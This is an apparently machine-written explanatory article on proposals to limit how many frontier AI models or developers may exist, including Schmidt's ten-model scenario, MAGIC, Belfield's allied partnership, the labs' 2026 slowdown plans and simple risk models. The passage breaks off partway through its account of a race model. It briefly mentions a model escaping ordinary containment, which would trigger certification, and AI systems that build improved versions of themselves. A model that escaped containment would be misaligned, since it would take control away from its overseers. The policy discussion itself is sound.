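# Proposals to cap the number of frontier AI models worldwide

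## What is the ten-model idea?

Proposals to cap the number of frontier AI models would limit how many may exist worldwide at one time, or how many organisations may build them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as better ones appear. The case for a cap starts from the idea that officials can inspect, protect and bargain over a few systems in known places much more easily than thousands in unknown ones.

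The best-known version comes from Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until January 2018, according to CNA's *Former Google CEO Schmidt owns 1% stake in Anthropic, Bloomberg reports*. In an interview released by the podcast *Moonshots* on 17 July 2025, he described a scenario with ten frontier models: five in the United States, three in China and two elsewhere. He told his hosts that he was making the numbers up and explained why he doubted the scenario would hold.

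### The scenario

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers find good values for the weights through training, in which they pass huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One of Schmidt's interviewers put the largest training runs at 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP or more (10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros). Arithmetic on that scale needs buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is why Schmidt talks about models and data centres almost interchangeably.

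The transcript of the Moonshots (2025) interview is machine-made and does not label its speakers, so Schmidt's exact words should be checked against the recording, but the argument is clear enough. Schmidt had been talking about the rivalry between the United States and China, and had asked his listeners to imagine themselves in 1938, with Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb on the president's desk. (Einstein signed it in 1939.) He said a clever person at that moment would have foreseen that both sides would get the bomb and would then have to negotiate hard to avoid destroying each other. He wanted the same conversation about AI to begin early. One of the hosts then remarked that rivals can catch up fast by copying what a leading model has learned, and that knowledge useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can leak out the same way. Schmidt replied with the ten-model idea.

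If the world has ten models in five to ten years, each in a data centre that draws several gigawatts (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power station), he said the stakes would be so high that governments would nationalise all ten in some way. In China the state would own them; he did not say what nationalisation would look like in America. He said the data centres would have guards like those at a US plutonium storage site he had visited, a base inside another base with even more machine guns around the inner one. Later in the conversation, the two models outside the great powers were assigned, half in jest, to Dubai and Israel, and Brussels was passed over.

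Schmidt said such a world would absolutely be geopolitically stable, because everyone would know where the sites were and one country's president could call another's to reach an agreement. Knowing the locations matters because a government can then watch the sites and, if relations get bad enough, threaten them. Schmidt had made this argument in a deterrence paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, which Fortune (2025) covered as a warning against an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. Direct talks between presidents matter because a promise about a model means little unless the person making it controls the model.

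State ownership may matter less here than it seems to, since an identifiable owner who answers to a government might be enough. In a talk in May 2026, Schmidt made nearly the same point about privately owned American models, saying that companies control the big ones, so the police and the military know whom to call.

Stability here means peace between governments. It does not cover whether the models would behave as their owners wished, or whether the governments holding them would treat their own citizens well. Schmidt also conceded that his reasoning about deterrence assumed that all the contenders reach superintelligence at roughly the same time. If one contender gets there a year early, the others have much less to bargain with. He defined superintelligence that week as "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans" in a LinkedIn post quoted by Fortune (2025).

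The scenario also includes no treaty fixing the number at ten, no authority allocating places, and no penalty for an eleventh developer. Schmidt simply supposes that the world looks like this, and it might, because the data centres are so large that very few organisations could pay for one. He did not go further in the interview and propose a number cap, meaning a legal limit on how many frontier models or developers of them may exist. Retellings can easily lose this distinction. *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), a written summary of the episode, omits the "if" and says that Schmidt "predicts the endgame is 10 nationalized super-models".

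### Schmidt's doubts

Schmidt called the arrangement stable, then immediately considered what would happen if its premise were false. Technology might improve until a small server could do what now takes a giant data centre. Such servers would spread throughout the world, all running open-source models, and he said that no control regime exists for them. "Open source" is a common term, but "open-weight" is more exact for a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall copies of the weights after publishing them.

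Schmidt thought the premise might still hold because training frontier models is so expensive. He pointed to the computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that trained Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips at about $50,000 each, or roughly $10 billion of equipment in one building. He said that if frontier AI keeps needing machines like that, we are okay, because we will be able to know where they are. He reported that companies with closed models believe open-weight developers cannot keep up with training on this scale, and he wondered how anyone would raise $50 billion for a data centre whose product is free. But if many scattered computers can produce intelligence, he expected a great deal of trouble from terrorists and North Korea.

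A few minutes later, one of the hosts raised the problem of theft. In a film about a rogue AI, the host observed, soldiers end the threat by blowing up the data centre, but in real life the finished model can be taken out of the building. Training may take a whole data centre, but the host reckoned that the resulting weights would run on four or eight chips, in a box that could sit on a table. Eight chips are one part in 25,000 of the Memphis cluster. Guarding the data centre would not stop someone from running stolen weights elsewhere. A box that runs one copy of a model can't do as much work as a data centre that runs a great many, but one copy could be enough for some purposes, such as advice on building a weapon.

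Schmidt accepted the point, called it an example of the proliferation problem (the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders), and said he was not convinced that these systems would be held in only ten places. His own reason was that even if there were ten great models, their owners would also have smaller versions that were nearly as intelligent. He expected ten models at the top, then a hundred, a thousand, a million and a billion at lower levels of complexity. The model on a future phone, he said, might be a thousand or ten thousand times smaller than the largest and still be very powerful.

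Distillation, which Schmidt had explained earlier in the interview, makes the descent easier. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer could ask the stronger model ten thousand questions and train its own model on the answers. Schmidt said that Americans accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of catching up this way. An owner can also distil its own flagship model into a cheaper one to sell.

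These doubts weaken the case for a cap in different ways. Better security can make theft rarer. Smaller versions come from the permitted developers, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to control what those developers sell as well as how many of them there are. To deal with open-weight models from outside the ten, a cap would have to cover people who never agreed to it. Frontier training on small servers would be the worst case, because inspectors would no longer have a large site to look for. A difficulty underlying all four is that a cap limits the number of models at the very top, while the danger depends on how much capability an attack requires. For example, guarding the ten best models does not help much if the hundredth-best is good enough to assist an attack with a pathogen.

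### Earlier and later versions

Schmidt had been describing something similar for more than a year. According to *Ex-Google CEO on Government AI Policy & Deepfakes*, a summary of his April 2024 appearance on *Moonshots*, he expected a small number of heavily regulated systems with artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), alongside many mid-sized open models. He had also used most of the same imagery that year in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*. There he said he suspected that the United States and China would each eventually have a small number of extremely powerful computers that could invent things on their own, kept on army bases with a nuclear power source, barbed wire and machine guns. These computers would be more capable than anything a government would want to give to competitors, or to its own citizens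 without permission.

The 2024 picture is more careful than the famous ten-model scenario in one respect, because it includes the smaller models that are a problem for that scenario. It places the few guarded machines among many weaker, widely available systems. The danger then depends on where the line between the two classes falls and whether it stays there. Schmidt was not confident that it would stay. He expected regulators to eventually bind the leading Western firms tightly, but worried that everyone else would escape. He said nearly all the work he had seen on his latest visit to China began with open-source models from the West.

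The number ten came up again twice in 2026, with a different meaning each time. In March, during a discussion at Diamandis's Abundance Summit about which companies would win, Schmidt asked how many the world had room for. According to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he answered that there would be at least ten at this scale: most in the United States, a few in China, perhaps one or two in Europe, possibly one in India and none in Russia. He again said that he was making the numbers up. This was a forecast about capital. He estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion, so ten sites of two gigawatts each would cost a trillion dollars. "At least ten" is also a minimum, whereas a cap would set a maximum, and he was counting companies, any of which may own several models.

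In May 2026 Schmidt came closer to discussing how a limit might be agreed. He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy organisation that he co-founded and chairs, and was prompted by Mythos, an Anthropic model that could carry out cyberattacks. He counted four or five powerful models in the United States, at least three in China and a few others, and rounded the total to ten. He then asked how to organise a world like that, and whether all the players could meet and agree to limitations. The transcript in Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt* is also machine-made, and garbles Mythos's name at one point.

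He quickly saw that a country could gain a significant advantage over a rival that complied with the agreement by building something better than it allowed. He compared this to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, whose members gain by pumping more than their quotas. He said countries do not yet have a shared language for handling the problem, though he believed the Trump administration wanted to start working on it. Such an agreement is easier to negotiate among a small number of parties, but each would still be tempted to cheat, so it would depend heavily on verification (the means by which parties check that the others comply).

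His estimate of China's position, which bears directly on the scenario, also changed over this period. In the *Noema* interview he put China about two years behind the United States. In July 2025 he said this had been clearly wrong, citing DeepSeek. By May 2026 he put the lag at six months or less, and he objected that China was spreading its open-weight models around the world, outside American control. UDN's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰*, a Chinese-language report, covers his interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in which he said China was about six months behind but winning because its models were cheap or free. On 22 October 2026, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he told a San Francisco conference that most countries would end up using Chinese models.

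These are one man's estimates, and he has revised them sharply before. If they are even roughly right, the release of model weights would weaken a ten-model limit. In Schmidt's picture, three of the ten models belong to China, and the Chinese developers he has in mind publish their weights. If their models trail the American frontier by six months, anyone with enough chips could download and run a system that only a guarded data centre could have run half a year earlier. A workable cap would therefore have to restrict what the holders publish, and China would have to give up a strategy that Schmidt thinks is succeeding.

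Schmidt did not propose a cap in any of the interviews and talks described above, though he made other recommendations. In *Noema* he proposed a no-surprise rule, under which a country about to train something completely new at the frontier would tell the other side, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge one another's missile launches. In July 2025 he wanted the American government to require knowledge of where all the advanced chips are. In May 2026 he called for agreement among many parties on dangerous open-weight models, without saying what it should contain. He spoke most clearly about restraint at the Abundance Summit, where he said, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down", and asked instead for lines that AI must not cross, giving the protection of children as an example. He also said there that no government or single corporation could stop or control the technology.

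### Schmidt's interests

Schmidt has invested in several parts of the industry that a cap would reshape. He owns about 1 per cent of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in October 2026 as *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake*. He invested tens of millions of dollars in 2021, when the company was valued at $461 million, and Bloomberg could not establish whether he has since sold any shares. At Anthropic's latest private valuation of $965 billion, the stake would add nearly $10 billion to his fortune. He has also invested in the AI companies Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs.

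He sells to the industry as well. Bolt, his data-centre developer, plans campuses in West Texas that would initially run on natural gas, and he told Fortune (2026) that they would help to meet "virtually infinite demand for compute". He also runs the rocket maker Relativity Space. At the Abundance Summit, he said he favoured putting data centres in orbit because he part-owned a rocket company. According to the 2024 podcast summary, he also chairs Sandbox AQ, which works on quantum simulation.

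A cap on the number of models could benefit some of these holdings. If Anthropic held one of five American places, the law would protect it from new competitors, and demand for vast, guarded data centres would benefit the people who build them. But the same rule could hurt an investor in smaller AI companies, and in the July interview Schmidt gave reasons to doubt that the technology would stay confined to ten places, which suggests he was not promoting a cap. His interests fit more closely with his advice to build fast and not slow down. They are a reason to treat his forecasts of demand with care, but they have little bearing on whether stolen weights will run on eight chips.

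### How a number cap differs from other limits

In public debates about slowing or restricting AI, people tend to conflate several different measures. The easiest way to distinguish them is to ask what each would do to an eleventh company in a world that already has ten frontier developers.

Under a number cap of ten, an eleventh company may not build a frontier model unless a place falls vacant, however careful the company is or modest its plans. A place is one of the permitted positions under the cap, and the company, government or consortium holding it is a permitted developer. A treaty that adopted Schmidt's figures would be an example of a number cap. The cap does not restrict what the ten permitted developers may do, so they could train models as large as they liked, as fast as they could afford.

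A compute cap, by contrast, bans every training run above a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. An eleventh company could still train models below the limit, but no company could exceed it. The Biden administration used the same figure in a milder policy. As Schmidt described it in July 2025, models above 10²⁶ needed regulation and models below it did not, but developers were free to exceed the threshold. He added that the Trump administration had since ended the policy.

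Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy an authority before it trains or releases a model. Any company that passes gets a licence, whether it is the eleventh or the fiftieth. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, which comes close to licensing. Licensing can gradually become a cap on numbers if the tests become so expensive that only ten companies can afford to pass them.

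Limits on pace restrict how quickly AI capabilities advance but not how many companies develop them. An eleventh company could still enter the field, provided it followed the same limit as the others. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for such a limit.

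A moratorium stops the work for everybody, usually for a fixed period. A well-known example is the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in development, which CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* mentions in its account of the 2026 debate. Siegler noted that there was no formal agreement to pause or slow down in August 2026, although the leading companies seemed to him to be slowing down.

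Real proposals combine these measures. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow improvements in frontier capabilities whenever safeguards could not keep up, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. According to CzechCrunch, Amodei's idea was that companies in democratic countries would agree on a limit to the speed of unchecked progress, and a model that showed a dangerous ability, such as escaping from ordinary containment, would need certification before its developer went further. This combines a limit on pace with something like a licence. Neither part limits the number of developers, so an eleventh company that met the standards could continue.

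## Who else has proposed confining frontier AI to a few developers?

Schmidt described a world with ten frontier models, but he did not call for it. Others have called for similar limits. Most of them want fewer developers than he imagined, and the most common proposal is to allow only one.

### One developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international institution that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Governments would create it by treaty. Each signatory would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory, which supply almost all AI developers with computers, to refuse any training run above a set size. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which only MAGIC could exceed.

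That limit is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule would therefore have reserved for MAGIC a class of model that companies were already selling when the proposal appeared. The training runs that Schmidt's interviewer described in 2025 are at least a hundred times the limit. None of the companies in Schmidt's count could go on building frontier models under such a treaty. Hausenloy and his co-authors also expect to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same compute.

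With no rivals, MAGIC would have little reason to hurry. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make provably safe versions, moving on to stronger models only if that worked. If it could not prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be specialised scientific tools, such as those for medical research, and member countries would share the benefits. The site would resemble Schmidt's guarded data centres, with computers cut off from the internet, scientists working in separate compartments, and prison for anyone who leaked secrets. Singapore is the paper's example of a suitable place, because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

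*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and adds a lower one. Its argument was first made for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Companies would face no restrictions below the lower limit. Between the two limits, a company would need to give a regulator positive evidence that its system was safe. Only MAGIC could develop systems above the higher limit. MAGIC would also set the limits, certify the national regulators, and maintain a "kill switch", an emergency system for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use.

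MAGIC would both build the most capable AI in the world and set the limit on how capable everyone else's could be. A company with both roles would have an obvious motive to keep the limit low. MAGIC would have no shareholders, but its member governments might come to value the monopoly for other reasons. The two papers say little about how those governments would make decisions or settle disagreements.

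Neither Hausenloy and colleagues, who set political feasibility aside, nor Miotti explains why the great powers would agree to their proposals. In Miotti's timetable, one large country would cap training compute at home and draft a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year of the UK summit, but no such treaty followed.

The idea of a single legal site predates MAGIC. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, wrote an essay for the *Financial Times* against the race to what he called "God-like AI". He imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility where all work on such systems would take place, and attempts anywhere else would be illegal. Miotti quotes the essay repeatedly, and MAGIC is close to a worked-out version of Hogarth's sketch, with a compute limit and a list of duties added.

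Tolga Bilge, an AI policy researcher, has drafted a treaty that would set up a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to build models and study safety (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Only this laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. On Belfield's figures, that range runs from about a third of the compute used for GPT-3, a 2020 model, to slightly more than was used for GPT-4. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others has the same structure but sets no compute thresholds. A joint international laboratory would handle systems whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and no one could build systems of "unacceptable" risk until there were adequate means of controlling them.

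MAGIC could eventually build a system far more capable than any existing model, and whoever governed MAGIC would control that system. Bilge's laboratory would have a hard ceiling on compute, so it could not build such a system unless it found ways to do much more with the same amount. The ceiling would also make the laboratory less attractive for governments to join.

A single frontier developer could instead emerge after a period in which everyone is restricted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute for everybody, and asks what would have to happen before they loosened the cap. One condition he considers, taken from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that a global AI project has been created. The signatories could then let the project exceed the cap while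 everyone else stayed below it.

Finke considers this because the leading companies say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety, but each fears that the others would overtake it. A single project would remove that fear. He also recognises that governments might never create it, because it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any one of its members. If the agreement named a country whose participation was essential, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. Finke rates the condition high for ease of verification but low for precedent and for preserving national sovereignty, and leaves it out of his final recommendation. He prefers a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

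### A few developers

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single laboratory might be bad at research, and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They therefore allow that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. In support, they cite an article in *The Economist* and a set of answers on his website by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most-cited AI researchers, both from the summer of 2023. They warn that a network would involve compromises on security and control, which is plausible, since each extra site gives thieves and spies another target.

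The network plan's "fewer than ten" is the closest any of these plans comes to a legal limit at around Schmidt's number. The similarity is mostly in the number, since the network's laboratories would share a mission and answer to one international body, whereas Schmidt's ten models belong to rivals.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants the United States and its allies to merge their frontier projects. His partnership would include the American government, allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and elsewhere, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which America leads and its allies help pay for. The data centres would be in the United States. The American government would make decisions after informing or consulting its partners, whose main protection would be their ability to complain or leave. Belfield considered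 voting systems like those of existing international bodies, but expected them to cause deadlock or allow the American government to be outvoted.

The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow with each new generation of chips. In the fourth of five phases it would take in the remaining private and national projects, though Belfield says this would not involve banning private developers from frontier training. Instead, for a specified period, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. When the partnership moved on to better chips, licensed organisations in member countries could have the old ones. A company that stayed outside could train smaller models or build on the partnership's.

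For a company that needs the newest chips, a supplier's refusal to sell has nearly the same practical effect as a ban. The arrangement would be easier to reverse, though, and governments might be able to introduce it gradually without passing a law that set a numerical cap. Belfield acknowledges that it would concentrate power, taking the West from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. He replies that rising costs are already causing much of this concentration. He thought a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and five gigawatts of electricity, which would put it out of reach of almost every company in the world.

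He disagrees with Schmidt about nationalisation, which he considers very unlikely in America. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. A partnership would let the companies keep making money. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

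China would stay outside the partnership, and export controls would keep it short of advanced chips. The number of frontier developers worldwide would therefore depend on how well those controls worked. If they failed, there would be two or more, and the plan does not limit how many China could have. In the last phase, the partnership would negotiate with its adversaries and could accept inspections like those in arms-control treaties.

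Bengio also co-wrote a plan that would increase the number of developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo by 29 people from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project for middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers". These countries have good researchers and some computing capacity, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo cites October 2025 estimates that put the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (an advanced Nvidia chip), China at 231,000, and the rest of the G7 at 79,000 combined.

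The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than its member states, because a frontier laboratory needs many strong researchers in one place. Members could contribute money, computers, data or people, and some licensing rights might depend on how much each put in. Appointed managers would run it day to day under the members' oversight, so it could act faster than international bodies usually do. The memo projects that a leading training run in 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion and its computing cluster about $20.6 billion, though it warns these figures are unreliable. It advises against trying to match American spending at first and recommends betting on new methods, particularly ones that make AI more trustworthy.

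The blueprint contains no prohibitions. Under Schmidt's scenario, the joint project would be a natural candidate for one of the two places outside America and China. The blueprint leaves open whether the founders would license their models, run them centrally or release them for anyone to use. Open release would create another source of the uncontrolled copies that a cap is meant to prevent.

| Proposal | Who may build frontier AI | What others may not do | Who governs | Who proposed it |
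|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international institution | Train above 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments that sign the treaty | Hausenloy and colleagues |
| The Island | One secure facility | Build "God-like AI" | Only sketched | Ian Hogarth |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | One laboratory, up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Train above 10²³ FLOP | An international institution under a treaty | Tolga Bilge |
| Global AI project | One project, after a period of restriction | Train above the agreed limit | Governments that sign the agreement | Discussed, but not recommended, by Finke |
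| Network of laboratories | Fewer than ten coordinated laboratories | As under MAGIC | As under MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues, citing Yoshua Bengio |
| Allied partnership | One project for the US and its allies | No formal ban, but the newest chips may be unavailable | The US government, consulting allies and companies | Belfield |
| Schmidt's scenario | Owners of ten models | No rule stated | National governments | Eric Schmidt, as a forecast |
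| Oxford blueprint | Anyone, plus a new joint project | Nothing | Member governments, through appointed managers | Abecassis and colleagues |

Most people who want a binding limit want a monopoly. Nobody in the table proposes a legal cap of five or ten competing developers. A cap of ten would still leave ten companies racing each other, and it would start an argument over which companies get a place. A plan for a single developer avoids both problems.

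### What the laboratories' leaders proposed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading companies began asking for fairly detailed rules on frontier AI. None of the main proposals specifies how many developers there should be.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body, funded by AI companies, that would set standards and review new models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling in the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in July, compares his plan to FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers under federal supervision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modeled on the one that oversees aviation, with power to block releases from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and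 companies and give those that complied access to frontier models and markets.

All three resemble licensing, so an eleventh company could still qualify. Axios reports that critics fear the rules could end up protecting the largest firms, but FINRA supervises thousands of brokers, and a similar body would have no built-in reason to limit the number of developers to ten.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on the pace of AI development. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the plan in his September essay, which begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, with badges, laptops and employee-level access. He then listed possible agreements with authoritarian governments, from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves;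 and a substantial slowdown of the whole field.

He defended the speed limit with an analogy from the Cold War, when "capping the number of missiles limited the potential for destruction" and left each side its deterrent. The treaties he had in mind limited how many missiles each side could have, not how many countries could have them, so the analogy does not support a cap on the number of developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the limits for everybody. Control over the rules can be concentrated in this way even when the rules let anyone develop frontier AI.

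Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, used these ideas to outline American legislation. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the government would block models from passing certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

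He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes it as a waiting period before a developer could use its latest model to train future ones. The developer could continue other work in the meantime. The pause is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps to make the next one. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought AI assistance was much of the reason.

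The rule would make every developer wait, so it would not favour a closed group of incumbents. It might even keep more companies competitive, since a company that cannot immediately use its best model to develop the next one is less likely to get far ahead. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which he called substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejected a full pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

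Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to stop at an agreed level of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he suggested using perplexity, along with other measurements, to say where that level is. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To measure perplexity, testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

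perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower the perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

No model can score below 1 on this definition, but the figures Stanciuc reports for OpenAI's models fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Stanciuc must be using a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one, but does not identify it. Companies would need to agree on the scale and the test passages for a shared limit to be meaningful.

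Perplexity has an advantage over the compute limits in the treaty proposals because it measures the result of training rather than the amount of computation used. It would therefore reflect improvements from a more efficient algorithm, which a limit in FLOP would not. But later training or better tools can make a model much more useful, and more dangerous, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also improve a model's score by training it on the test passages. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to address both problems. He proposed that companies remain below the limit until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better ways to monitor it, but he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

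Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued on 30 November for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, The Business Times reports. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

Unlike a cap on the number of frontier models, a limit on capability could increase the number of frontier developers. If the leading companies stopped at an agreed level, those behind them could keep improving until they reached it too.

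## Would fewer developers be safer?

People who want only one or a few frontier laboratories argue that every extra developer is another chance of a disaster, that rivals neglect precautions to win, and that a small group can bargain and guard its sites more easily than a large one. Having fewer developers can bring one of these benefits without the others. A merger between two companies, for example, removes a rival but may leave just as many computers running.

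### More chances of a disaster

Suppose that each developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that events at one developer have no effect on the others. One developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and n developers all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, three developers give a total risk of about 3 per cent, ten give about 10 per cent, and thirty give about 26 per cent. On these figures, going from ten developers to three removes more than two thirds of the risk.

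The calculation keeps each developer's risk (p) the same while the number of developers (n) changes, but a cap could easily change both. Three developers with a 4 per cent risk each give a total risk of about 11.5 per cent, which is higher than the total for ten developers at 1 per cent each. The break-even point is about 3.3 per cent per developer, so a cut from ten to three helps only if each remaining developer's risk ends up less than about 3.3 times what it was before.

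Cutting the number of developers from ten to three could raise or lower p. The three remaining companies could afford better safety teams, and inspectors would have more time for each. But those companies would also inherit the customers, chips and researchers of the seven that closed, and would probably train more models. If the danger comes from each training run, the number of companies may hardly matter. Thirty runs that each carry a 1 per cent risk give a total risk of 26 per cent, whether thirty companies do one each or three companies do ten each.

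The formula also assumes that disasters are independent. In practice, developers hire from the same pool of researchers and copy one another's methods. If they all rely on the same safety technique and it has a hidden flaw, they may all fail together. In the extreme case, where either every developer fails or none does, the risk is 1 per cent for any number of developers, so a cap would not reduce it.

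Some harmful events, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, happen if just one developer decides to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies decisions of this kind. In an example from the paper, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

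"The Unilateralist's Curse" models a group of people who all want what is best for the world. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A harmful action therefore happens if even one person overestimates its value by enough, which is more likely in a bigger group. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one person does so is about 40 per cent with three people, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

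These figures come from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, but p is now the probability that a developer makes a mistake of judgement. Better engineering can prevent accidents, but it can't correct a developer's honest misjudgement about whether to release a model. A group can correct such misjudgements without removing any of its members. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, taking a majority vote, or deferring to an institution with authority over the decision. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference the following year.

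People can even protect against the curse without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it to be above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the idea that the curse affects any group of agents, however they reason. So the curse is at least as good an argument for making release decisions jointly as it is for a cap.

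Bostrom and his co-authors also give an example that should worry supporters of a cap. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. An agreement among those governments would not have stopped the magazine.

### Cutting safety to win

So far p has been a fixed number. But in a race, each developer chooses how careful to be, and its choice may depend on how many rivals it has. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

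In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

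µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 5, a team that abandons all its precautions gains an advantage equal to a fifth of the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 1, the advantage equals the whole gap.

Teams also differ from the public in what they want. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

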